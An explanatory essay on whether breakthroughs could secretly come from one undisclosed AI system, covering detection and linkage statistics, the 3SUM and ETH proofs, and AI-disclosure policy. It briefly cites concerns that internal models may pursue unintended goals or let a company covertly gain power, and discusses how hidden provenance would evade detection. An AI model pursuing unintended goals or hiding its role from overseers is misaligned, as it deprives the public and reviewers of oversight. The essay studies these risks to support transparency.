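# Could we tell whether a wave of scientific breakthroughs came from one hidden AI?

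## What a hidden common source would be, and why it is hard to find

A hidden source is an AI system, together with whoever runs it, whose research results other people publish or patent without naming the source. Such a source is now practical because AI systems do first-rate research, including proofs in theoretical computer science in October 2026, and some of these systems are internal models, which their developers use but have not released. The public knows that AI contributed to those proofs because people disclosed it. Otherwise, readers would have seen papers with human names on them.

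A result's provenance is the record of how it came about (the people, models, data and computing behind it). A finished paper or patent includes only as much of that record as its authors choose to disclose. Suppose a single undisclosed AI system produced twenty important results in one year, and they appeared under twenty sets of names. Outsiders would see a good year for science and would not know that one organisation had the ability to produce many such results.

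### Three ways to publish without naming the source

In the simplest scenario, a company passes results to outside authors. Its internal model proves a theorem or designs a molecule, and an academic group receives the outline, checks it, writes it up and publishes it without mentioning the AI. This would break publishing rules. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) recounts how the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics barred AI from authorship in 2023 and told researchers to declare its use. Few papers include a declaration, however. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found declarations in 3.7% of sampled engineering articles from 2025, which is a lower bound on actual use. The share was 7.0% at Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration, and zero at the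 American Chemical Society. In economics, *AI and the research assistant* (2026) compared such statements with the output of a classifier for AI-like prose and found that only about one in eight of the flagged working papers disclosed any AI use. Because papers normally have no AI statement, a missing one doesn't help identify a hidden source.

A company could also file patents through other firms, including some with no visible tie to it, and the patent forms would not reveal this. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) allows only humans as inventors, treats AI as a tool, and presumes that the people named on the form are the real inventors. An examiner who follows that presumption does not investigate whether an AI model produced the invention.

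Or a state programme could run a model in a closed facility and release selected results in many fields through universities and institutes over several years. It would keep anything of military value secret. Some of the scientists named on the papers might not know where the key idea came from. These scenarios are hypothetical.

### Why the prospect worries people

The worry is part of a wider argument about internal models. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, criticised safety policies that centred on testing a model before its release. Such tests suit products like cars and toys, which endanger the public once customers have them. But a powerful model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal it, it may pursue goals its makers did not intend, or a few employees may secretly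 use it for their own ends. METR also objected on grounds of consent, arguing that the public has a right to know what is going on if a lab imposes risks on the public and may gain immense power from what it builds.

Chip purchases and data-centre construction have so far given outsiders some warning of AI progress. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that a company might advance quickly without these signs if it used its AI systems to improve their successors through better software alone. In the report's worked example, AI raises the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to ninefold, so a year's progress takes six months. The company, or a small group within it, could then accumulate economic and political power without "any externally visible warning shots". The scenario has little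 data behind it, and the report acknowledges how little is public. But some gap between internal and public models certainly exists. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Laws on internal models may give officials some view of what companies have. For everyone else, the results that leave the company could be among the few pieces of evidence they can examine.

But companies gain commercially by announcing what their systems can do. The forum post *speculating on secret intelligence explosions* lists fundraising and hiring among the reasons AI companies build in public today. They even announce models they are holding back. According to *The Deferral Trap*, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to release publicly. *Beware delaying public deployment*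 dates the first internal use of Mythos to February 24, six weeks before the announcement. That is well short of the usual gap between a new capability and its announcement, which *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guessed in 2025 to be three to nine months.

How reassuring this is depends on the scenario. A company that holds a famous theorem gets most of the theorem's value from the credit, so it has a strong reason to claim it. A patent's value lies in the exclusive right, which is worth as much under another firm's name. A state programme has no investors to impress. The forum post adds that hiring matters less once AI does the work, and that a company could raise money on weaker models or by serving a few rich clients. It calls a secret "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". A developer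 could also announce a model but not disclose particular results that came from it, and the Mythos example doesn't address that possibility.

### Detection, attribution and linkage

Detection means deciding whether AI contributed to a result. Attribution means deciding which AI system or operator contributed. Linkage means deciding whether two or more results have the same source, even if that source is unidentified.

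Forensic scientists have long distinguished tracing evidence to a particular source from showing that two pieces of evidence share a source. Ommen, Saunders and Neumann (2015), in *A Note on the Specific Source Identification Problem in Forensic Science*, use broken glass as their example. Whether some fragments came from one particular window is a specific-source question, and the analyst needs the fragments, a sample from that window and samples from other windows. Whether two sets of fragments came from the same window is a common-source question. Outsiders have no equivalent sample from an undisclosed internal model, because nobody has acknowledged any text or proof as its work. They can still compare the suspicious results with one another, but showing that the results share a source would not identify that source. *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019) ran both calculations on simulated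 data and found that the common-source figure tends to overstate the evidence when an analyst uses it to answer the specific-source question.

Current tools do some of these jobs much better than others. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading AI models to identify who had written a single text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 0.01% of English texts written by humans. The three best models named the right company about 98% of the time or more for stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Attempts to name the exact model nearly always failed. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest of the group, was right for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, but for 64% of texts from three models that had been public since before mid-2025.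 It seems that a specific model's writing can be recognized only after the model has been public for some time, and an internal model has never been public.

Writing style could help identify a hidden model from a well-known lab, because it might write like the lab's other models. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised the company behind two models that were released after it. But style helps only if some of the model's prose survives into the published paper, and outside authors would normally rewrite it. The ideas may still be recognisable after rewriting. When people retold a model's story ideas in their own words, Fable 5.2 still recognised the ideas as a machine's 98% of the time, though Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time. The 98% figure may not carry over from fiction to proofs or chemical syntheses, where the subject dictates much of the content.

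Attribution also depends on which answers a test allows. In closed-set attribution, the analyst chooses among known candidates. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025) defines its task this way for synthetic images, with every test image coming from a generator already in the training set. Open-set attribution allows that the source may be none of the known candidates. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) describes image tools that do this with an explicit "unknown" class. A closed-set test applied to a hidden model's output would always wrongly attribute it to a known model.

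Removing the list of candidates does not fully solve the problem. Desai and colleagues gave their models no list, and the three best still attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. The likely cause is distillation, which means training one model on another's output and can transfer the other model's style.

Identifying the model behind a set of papers does not identify its operator, because a public model has many unconnected users. If forty papers share the fingerprint of one public model (an unintended regularity in its output), the natural explanation is that forty groups bought the same product. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) sets out the inferences in order: from statistical resemblance to a class of source, then to what a particular person did, and then to whether that person broke a rule. Each step needs its own evidence.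 One operator can also spread its work over several models and leave no common fingerprint. Identifying the model comes close to identifying the operator only when the model is internal, because so few people can use it. In that case, however, outsiders have nothing to compare the papers with.

### What rarity does to a good test

Even a test that works can mislead if hidden-source papers are rare. How common something is before any test is its base rate. Write π for the base rate, s for the share of true cases that a test catches, and f for the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then

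πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

In an invented example, a field has 10,000 papers, 20 of them from the hidden source, and a test catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The test flags 18 of the 20 and 499 of the other 9,980, so only 3.5% of its flags are right. On a shortlist of 200 breakthroughs that contains the same 20, the test flags 18 of the 20 and 9 of the other 180, so about 67% of its flags are right.

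| Search | Candidates | True cases | Right hits | Wrong hits | Share of hits that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers in the field | 10,000 papers | 20 | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| Shortlist of breakthroughs | 200 papers | 20 | 18 | 9 | 67% |
| Links within the shortlist | 19,900 pairs | 190 | 171 | 197 | 46% |

The test is identical in the first two rows. Schnell gives a similar example of a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and AI essays. When 1% of essays come from AI, 16% of its flags are correct, compared with 95% when half do. The same is true of real tools. *HALLMARK* (2026) examined language models as checkers of suspect citations and calculated that, if 2% of citations were bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms.

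A shortlist helps only if the hidden results are on it. If just 10 of the 20 made the list, about half of the flags would be wrong. If an operator released only solid but unremarkable papers, none of them would make the shortlist.

The 0.01% false-positive rate from Desai and colleagues cannot replace the 5% here, because it measures how often detectors mistake human text for AI text. In a search for one hidden source, the innocent papers also include every paper whose authors used some other model, openly or not. A detector could correctly flag all of those as AI-assisted without helping to find the hidden source.

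Testing for linkage means comparing pairs of results. Two hundred results make 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs, and the 20 hidden ones make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 true pairs. The table assumes a test that finds 90% of the true pairs and wrongly links only 1% of the others, a fifth of the earlier error rate. Even so, the false links outnumber the true ones. Across all 10,000 papers, there would be nearly 50 million pairs and about 2,900 false links for each true one.

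The same problem arises in DNA databases. Weir (2007), in *The rarity of DNA profiles*, discusses an Arizona database of 65,493 people in which two profiles matched at nine of the thirteen positions tested. The estimated probability of the shared profile was 1 in 754 million. But the database contains more than two billion pairs of people, so on a simple calculation the chance of at least one such match was about 94%.

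An investigator can do better by looking for groups of linked papers instead of single links. With the invented figures, each paper from the hidden source would link to about 17 of its 19 companions, while a paper from elsewhere would have about two false links among the other 199. A group of twenty papers with nearly all possible links between them would stand out. This method depends on the errors being random, and there is good reason to expect that they would not be.

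### Clues that share a cause

Suppose three clues each multiply the odds that a paper came from a hidden source by ten. If the clues are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1,000. Starting from 20 papers in 10,000, that raises the probability for a given paper from 0.2% to about 67%. If all three clues reflect the same fact, they multiply the odds only by ten, and the probability is about 2%. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) illustrates the mistake of counting the same evidence more than once with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a story in his newspaper and buys a second copy to check it.

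Detectors have made this mistake in practice. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. On average, a detector wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. If the detectors' errors had been independent, about three essays at most would have been flagged by all seven, but 18 were. Those essays used predictable wording, which several early detectors relied on directly or indirectly, so a unanimous verdict was much weaker evidence than seven independent verdicts would have been. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) makes the general point that hits sharing a model, a shortcut or a contaminated dataset are correlated. Together they carry only the weight of a smaller "effective count", which soon stops growing as more hits come in.

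The most awkward innocent explanation for an apparent hidden source is a shared public model. When a company releases a strong one, unconnected groups may all at once solve problems they had been stuck on, using similar methods and writing in similar prose. The timing, methods and style would then all point to a common source, and the dense group of links would appear as well, even though the groups shared only a model and not an operator. Kamitani and Shirakawa's remedy is to measure how often the evidence looks convincing when the thing being looked for is absent. Here that means running the whole test on papers by groups known to be unconnected that used the same public model in the same months. Papers from before such models existed would be easier to collect, but they would give a false-link rate that is far too low.

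## The 3SUM proof: an AI result rewritten by two people

On October 5, 2026, Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two central hypotheses in their branch of theoretical computer science. An internal Anthropic model had found the key algorithm. Anthropic gave the proof to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who rewrote it, extended it and published it under their own names. Outside authors working for a hidden source would do much the same, but without mentioning the AI. Alman and Vassilevska Williams named the AI on the first page, and Vassilevska Williams later described the original proof, so outsiders can see how much of the model's work remained after experts rewrote it.

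### The problems and the proof

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, searches from both ends for two others that cancel it out, which takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) asks for the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the classical algorithms take about n³ steps. Decades of work had produced only slight speed-ups, too small to lower either exponent. Researchers therefore hypothesized that no algorithm could bring the exponent below 2 for 3SUM or below 3 for APSP.

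Many other hardness results depended on these hypotheses through reductions. A reduction from 3SUM to another problem turns a fast algorithm for that problem into a fast algorithm for 3SUM. While people believed that 3SUM was hard, every such reduction was evidence that the other problem was hard too. The new paper uses the reductions as algorithms. It solves one problem at the end of a chain of reductions faster than anyone had expected, which gives faster algorithms for 3SUM, APSP and many other problems. The exponent in the running time falls to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

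The improvement will not be noticeable in practice. For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so going from n² to n^1.9992 would save less than 2% of the work, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams warn that the notation hides enormous constant factors. The result matters because the hypotheses ruled out any improvement of this kind, however small.

The new algorithm multiplies matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. One table has N rows and D columns, and the other has D rows and N columns, where D is far smaller than N. Their product has N² entries, but only N²/√D of them are needed. Computing those one at a time takes about D steps each, or N²√D in all. Computing the whole product with a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 takes slightly more than N² steps. Coppersmith's method splits the job repeatedly until only single multiplications remain. Claude's algorithm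 modifies it to skip the multiplications that contribute only to unneeded entries. Each needed entry requires one multiplication of its own but shares the others with many entries. The published version takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, fewer than it would take to write down the full product.

Anthropic was not trying to solve 3SUM when one of its employees used an internal research model on open problems in the theory of cryptography, including some encryption schemes that depend on a related network problem being hard. Claude was asked to verify and improve the schemes, but instead found a fast algorithm for the network problem, first for typical inputs and then for all inputs. The session ran to 16 million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes) with no human input. In September 2026 Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement,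 offered them compensation and gave them access to the public version of Claude. After they finished the paper, Anthropic used an internal model to check its main results in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

The Lean check matters for provenance because a verified proof is correct no matter who found it. A hidden source could therefore release machine-checked theorems without inviting many questions about their origin. A surprising experiment would invite more, because readers need to know who ran it and how before they can trust it.

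### What the rewriting removed

A week after the paper appeared, Vassilevska Williams listed the problems with the proof they received. Claude had reinvented tools it could have cited, omitted many citations, and used algebraic language the argument didn't need. Its algorithm relied on random choices, and a non-expert could not have read the text.

Little of this is left in the published version, and the raw proof's faults are gone. Alman and Vassilevska Williams replaced a reduction that Claude had supplied with published ones. They avoided the technical language of tensors and began with a well-known trick for multiplying two-by-two matrices so that newcomers can follow. The algorithms no longer need randomness for whole-number inputs. They also changed the numerical parameters, added pages of references and derived a version that answers questions about single entries of the product on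 demand.

Those faults in the raw proof would have been weak evidence of AI authorship anyway. A gifted mathematician from another field, unfamiliar with this one's habits, might also reinvent known tools and miss the relevant literature.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams used the public version of Claude for help with the paper's writing and figures and with checking details. A style test might therefore correctly flag the text as partly Claude's, but that help would explain the result whether or not an internal model had found the theorem. Many researchers now use a public model at some stage of preparing a paper, so traces of a model's style are poor evidence about where the ideas came from.

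The main algorithm in Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper is essentially the one that Anthropic shared, presented differently. Other people had also begun to rewrite it within weeks. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) still cites Coppersmith's 1982 paper and the 1981 work by Arnold Schönhage on which Coppersmith built. Although the choice of method survives rewriting, an investigator who used it to identify a hidden source would have been led to the wrong people in this case. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention in a footnote that they had tried similar approaches before, with other matrix identities, and failed. If they had left Claude out, their paper would have looked like the eventual success of those attempts.

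Removing the traces took people who knew the field, which makes secrecy harder. Vassilevska Williams said the job required expertise in both the theory of reductions and matrix multiplication. A company that wanted to release twenty results in twenty fields would need a group of experts for each, and every group would know that the idea had come from outside. The company could have the public version of a model do the rewriting, but someone would still have to judge whether the result would pass as an expert's work.

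Vassilevska Williams concluded that readers can hardly ever know whether a paper's ideas came from its authors or from a machine, or whose ideas the machine drew on. Authors can be unsure too, since a model may pass along another researcher's idea without attribution. Even an honest statement about AI use can therefore omit sources the authors don't know about. Still, the statement about AI use in the 3SUM paper is the paper's only clear sign that the algorithm came from an internal model.

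### Could a public model have found it?

Many of Vassilevska Williams's colleagues were alarmed that a company had a private model capable of such a proof, and asked how anyone outside the company could compete. She answered that this result had not required the private model. She could test this claim in an unusual way because she had been close to the proof herself.

In 2019 Jan van den Brand, Danupon Nanongkai and Thatchaphol Saranurak proposed the "hinted" matrix–vector conjectures. The conjectures concern a program that must multiply a table of numbers by a column of numbers as soon as the column arrives. The program first receives a hint, which is a set of columns that includes the one to come. It can multiply the table by every column in the hint right away, or wait and multiply it by only the column that arrives. The three researchers conjectured that no algorithm is substantially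 faster than both strategies.

Vassilevska Williams was convinced that the conjectures were false. She devised an approach for refuting them and tried it on one family of matrix identities, where it failed. Her doctoral student Shyan Akmal then tried several others without success and wrote up the attempts. Nobody had worked on the notes since March 2023. When Vassilevska Williams read Claude's proof, she recognised the approach from the notes, applied to an identity that she and Akmal had not tried.

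She gave the notes to two public Anthropic models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, along with Coppersmith's paper and the paper containing the conjectures. She told them to refute the conjectures using the approach in the notes and one of the two constructions in Coppersmith's paper, and not to use the internet or earlier chats. In a second prompt, she asked whether the same approach would solve the triangle problem to which 3SUM and APSP reduce. In a third, she gave them a paper on reductions and asked them to draw the final conclusion, though this step was unnecessary because experts already knew the reductions.

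| Task | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refute the conjectures, with Akmal's notes | Succeeded in 19 min 44 s | Succeeded in 27 min 1 s |
| Extend the method to the triangle problem | Succeeded in 30 min 44 s | Succeeded in about 45 min |
| Conclude that the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses are false | Succeeded in about 10 min | Succeeded in about 10 min |
| Refute the conjectures, without the notes | Failed in all three runs | Failed in all three runs |

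Both models reached the final conclusion but doubted it because it would have been so startling. In one run without the notes, Fable 5.1 reported that it did not think a refutation existed along that route. Vassilevska Williams estimated that she and Akmal had been about one hour of Claude's time from the theorem. Neither of them had been using language models for research. She thought other researchers might have been equally close.

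The experiment gives an outside observer less reason to treat a sudden solution to a famous problem as evidence of concentrated research capability, the ability of one or a few organisations to produce many important results. A group with an abandoned idea and a subscription to a public model could sometimes have produced the solution. An investigator who compiled a shortlist of surprising breakthroughs would have to allow for many such groups.

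The evidence for this is thin, however. Each model made four attempts at the conjectures, only one of them with the notes, and succeeded only in that one. If the notes had made no difference, the chance of both successes falling on the runs with notes would still have been one in sixteen. Vassilevska Williams expects that repeated runs would succeed, and anyone with the notes could check.

A more serious problem is that she chose the hints after she had seen the answer. She told the models that the conjectures were false and directed them to Coppersmith's paper, although she and Akmal had spent their time on other identities. She replies that the prompts contained only the old notes and a paper they both already knew, which earlier work on APSP had used. That is true, but the earlier work used the first of the two algorithms in Coppersmith's paper, and the new proof builds on the second.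 The models had to choose between two constructions, while a researcher in 2023 would first have had to think of trying that paper. The second prompt gave away more, since it specified the lopsided form of the triangle problem in which the method works. A fairer test would give the models abandoned notes on problems that are still open, along with many possibly relevant papers.

The experiment also doesn't show that the internal model was no better than the public ones. The internal model found the algorithm without Akmal's notes, while working on something else, and the public models failed six times without them. But this comparison is uneven too. The internal session ran to 16 million tokens, probably far more than the public models used. The paper describes only that session and doesn't report how many others Anthropic ran on similar problems without success. A better model, more tokens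 or more attempts could each explain the difference. To judge a company's capability from its published results, outsiders would need to know how many tokens and attempts it used, which they can't learn from a finished theorem.

The notes would also have made it easy to hide the AI's role. They are dated, they describe the right approach, and a student wrote them years before the model existed. If a hidden AI gave its results to people who had already worked on the same problems, each result would have a plausible human history without forgery.

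### How often authors disclose their use of AI

The text and the mathematics reveal little, so readers depend on what authors disclose. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge*, by Yongyuan He and Yi Bu, has the largest count of disclosures. He and Bu checked 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI in January 2025. Nearly all of these policies allowed AI and required disclosure. They then searched 164,579 full texts, including 75,172 papers published since 2023, of which only 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. Even then, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI-written text for each one that disclosed it.

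The policies seem to have had little effect on this. AI-assisted writing grew as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. Two thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy, which is close to those journals' share of the total. But some policies were probably too recent to have had much influence, and some journals collect the statement in a cover letter or an online form that readers never see. He and Bu could not tell light polishing from wholesale drafting. Their search covered only help with writing, so it does not show how often authors disclose that AI supplied an idea.

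Researchers may leave AI use undisclosed partly because they are confused about the rules. Oxford University Press surveyed more than 2,600 researchers and published the results in September 2026. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports that 74% were unclear about what they should disclose and that 44% feared disclosure would harm how others saw their work. One respondent, not knowing what to disclose, said they made sure that any AI use was "undetectable". According to Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026), 42% of respondents who had published an article in the past year said that the journal had asked about AI, 40% said that it had not and 18% were unsure. Among grant applicants, 61% said that nobody had asked. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) adds that nearly half of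 journal authors do not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use.

Only 36% of the researchers in the Oxford survey keep records of how they use AI. This may be the most important figure for questions about provenance. An author who doesn't disclose AI use can still answer honestly if an editor asks, but an author without records may be unable to work out which ideas came from a model.

Mathematicians disclose AI use much more often. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), De Bie read every new preprint in classical analysis and representation theory from one week of September 2026. Of the 152 papers, 53 (34.9%) disclosed AI use in the mathematics itself, eight disclosed it only for things like language or figures, and six stated that no AI was used. The other 85 (55.9%) had no statement.

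Neither the journal study nor the 2025 engineering sample has a share close to this one. The samples differ in field, date and type of publication, so the gap does not measure a trend. Still, four in five of the mathematicians who included a statement had used AI for mathematics. De Bie thinks the true share across all 152 papers is probably higher than a third.

De Bie also wrote to each paper's authors and received 33 replies. Several promised to add a statement, but some refuse on principle to name the model they used. Readers of their papers can tell that AI was involved, but not which model. De Bie recommends that authors state which models they used, for which parts of the work and in what role, and that they always disclose money or priority access from AI companies. The 3SUM paper does most of this, including disclosing the compensation that Anthropic offered, but it identifies the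 model only as an internal version of Claude.

Other mathematicians are asking for the same openness. About 60 researchers and policymakers met at Leiden University in the autumn of 2025, and their discussions led to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of June 2, 2026, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. It calls on mathematicians to disclose their use of AI tools, credit earlier work and take responsibility for what they publish. In Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, Jim Portegies, who led the project, says commercial interest pushes AI work on proofs "behind closed doors". In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal issued their own declaration. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* describes their alarm at a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and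 their field.

Two of the values in the Leiden text are that anyone with enough skill should be able to verify a proof without proprietary knowledge or equipment, and that results should be attributable to specific authors, who take the credit and the responsibility. A theorem secretly produced by a machine could fully satisfy the first and violate the second, and the usual checks in mathematics test only the first. The declaration is also voluntary. Companies that value their reputation among mathematicians may follow it, but a company running a hidden AI would have little reason to.

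### Should disclosure be compulsory?

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements about AI use. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers Kretschmer handled, at least 12 were low quality and relied heavily on AI. Half of those were obviously bad. The rest were harder to spot, and one received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but not the empty proofs later in the paper.

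One group of authors admitted in their reply to the referees that a language model had written their entire submission and that they had never read it. They were testing whether such papers could get past human reviewers, and planned to use the referees' comments to train their system. This is a small example of an operator submitting a machine's work as ordinary research, and it came to light because the operator disclosed it. Kretschmer suspects that AI companies were behind some of the other submissions, but SODA had hidden the authors' names from reviewers, so there was no way to check.

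SODA had a disclosure rule, but Kretschmer found that it was too vague to be useful, that violators rarely faced any penalty, and that few honest authors gave enough detail to help a reviewer. Kretschmer proposes a stricter and more specific requirement, which authors would treat as part of doing research, but does not claim that it would solve every problem.

Other researchers doubt that stricter rules would work. Turner (2026) argues against them in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, while admitting to requiring disclosures from students. Turner thinks the rules can't be enforced because a detector can't reconstruct how an author worked. For example, someone may get an argument from a model and then write every sentence alone. Turner also argues that honest authors have to explain themselves and attract suspicion, while dishonest ones don't disclose, and that a disclosure doesn't help a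 reviewer decide whether the results support the conclusions. Turner cites the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, which doesn't require general disclosures but expects authors to describe in the methods section any AI used to conduct the research.

Some of the burden comes from badly designed questions. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* (2026) points out that a blanket "we used AI" makes an author who wanted help with routine work look like one who got the central idea from a machine. It proposes a plain acknowledgement for routine help and a specific sentence only when the central idea came from AI. One commentator in Bradford's article for *The Scientist* wants publishers to drop exemptions such as the one for "light editing", which has no clear boundary. The two proposals conflict a little, since separating routine help from real contributions also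 requires a boundary. But for tracing a breakthrough to its source, where the main idea came from matters far more than who corrected the grammar, and a form could include a direct question about it.

Huiberts, in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, argues that even specific statements give too little detail, because naming the model that proved three lemmas assigns credit but doesn't describe a method. Mathematicians didn't need methods sections when they all worked in roughly the same way, by reading, thinking and talking at a whiteboard. Now that their methods differ, Huiberts wants a section of about a page on how the authors used the model.

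Turner's objection applies most strongly to an author working for a hidden source, because a form will not stop someone who has agreed to conceal where a proof came from. But at present papers don't normally say where their ideas came from, so this author can conceal the source without making a false statement. If every paper had to state the origin of its main ideas, the author would have to lie in writing. A journal could treat that as misconduct, and some prospective partners would refuse to sign.

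It would also help if honest authors named the model and version they used. Their statements would show which unconnected groups used the same public model, and a linkage test has to be tried on papers from such groups. The authors who refuse to name their model are withholding the information most needed for that test.

Journals could go further and require authors to keep their chat records for inspection. That would help when authors had used a public model themselves, but much less when a company had given them a finished proof. In the 3SUM case, an inspector might have found the algorithm the authors received and the confidentiality agreement in their files. But Anthropic ran the session that produced the algorithm, so the inspector would have had to ask the company to see how the model found it.

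## Two companies, one result: the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that hundreds of results in theoretical computer science assume. Within hours, Anthropic published its own refutation, found by an internal Claude model. If two little-known groups had posted these papers, an investigator might have suspected that one AI system was behind both. Because two companies each identified themselves as the operator of the model involved, the case can test how strongly near-simultaneous results suggest a single AI.

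### What the hypothesis ruled out

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether any setting of a row of switches satisfies every rule on a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and a setting satisfies the rule if at least one of the three is in its named position. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and a few hundred switches have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe.

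Researchers had found algorithms that avoid trying every setting, but the time these take still grows exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California, San Diego, conjectured that this is true of every algorithm for the problem. In symbols, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n switches in 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) stands for any quantity that becomes a vanishing fraction of n as n grows. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would contradict the hypothesis, because √n is such a quantity. One that took 2^(n/100) steps would be a huge improvement but would not contradict it, because the exponent is always a hundredth of n.

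OpenAI's algorithm falls between those two examples. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the exponent that OpenAI verified in Lean as a constant times n(log log n)²/√(log n). Divided by n, this exponent shrinks to zero as n grows, but extremely slowly. The algorithm won't help anyone solve a practical problem faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the parameters in OpenAI's paper, that the algorithm tries every setting of the variables on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

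Few experts expected the refutation. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (Alkan, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo was shocked, and that most researchers had thought stricter versions of the hypothesis would be disproved first. Volunteers have since rerun both companies' Lean proofs with independent checkers.

### What Hexagon records about a proof

Anthropic deposited its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), on Hexagon, a repository for mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to the entry's provenance statement, an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on October 16 "with 14M output tokens and no human input", and Anthropic researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The statement adds that an internal model at OpenAI "claims to have proven a similar result" independently and at the same time.

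Hexagon also labels each paper by who wrote most of the text and by how much of the argument humans understand. Anthropic's paper is labeled "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". Other deposits have labels such as "Primarily human-written text" and "Human understanding: all parts". The labels on human understanding respond to a worry that mathematicians had raised a month earlier. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations informed by more than 600 survey replies, restates the norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. It also asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. Anthropic's paper does not meet the norm on understanding, but readers can see that from its label.

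Neither label would expose a hidden source. Outside authors who received a machine's proof, studied it and rewrote it could truthfully choose "primarily human-written" and "all parts". The 3SUM paper could plausibly have carried both labels. Only the provenance statement covers where the idea came from, and it depends on the depositor's honesty. A human moderator looks at each deposit during Hexagon's trial period, but the repository does no peer review, and a moderator can't confirm a date or a token count from a manuscript.

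Even a truthful statement this short omits much of what a reader needs to judge independence. Anthropic's statement gives a date, a token count and the degree of human involvement. It omits the prompt, which might have told the model to look for a refutation, and whether the model could search the internet. Like the 3SUM paper, it also omits the number of failed sessions.

### Do the two proofs share an idea?

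No expert appears to have published a comparison of the two proofs' central ideas. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) and Anthropic both describe the results as independent, but researchers who never communicate can still use the same idea.

The theorems are similar. Both algorithms avoid random choices, and both count the settings that satisfy all the rules, although refuting the hypothesis requires only deciding whether one exists. OpenAI's theorem covers rules of any fixed length and limits the memory that the algorithm needs. Algebraic algorithms often add up a quantity over all possible settings, which gives the number of solutions without extra work. The shared counting would therefore suggest at most that both models had used methods of this kind.

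Anthropic's bibliography is a better guide to what to compare. Its 92 references include several works on tensors, which generalise tables of numbers to more dimensions, and a 2024 paper by Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski that connects a conjecture about tensors to the difficulty of a covering problem. They also include three works on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system in which even the grouping of a multiplication affects the answer. Few readers would expect octonions in a paper about switches and rules. If OpenAI's proof also relied on them, an investigator should ask whether the argument needs them or could have used something simpler.

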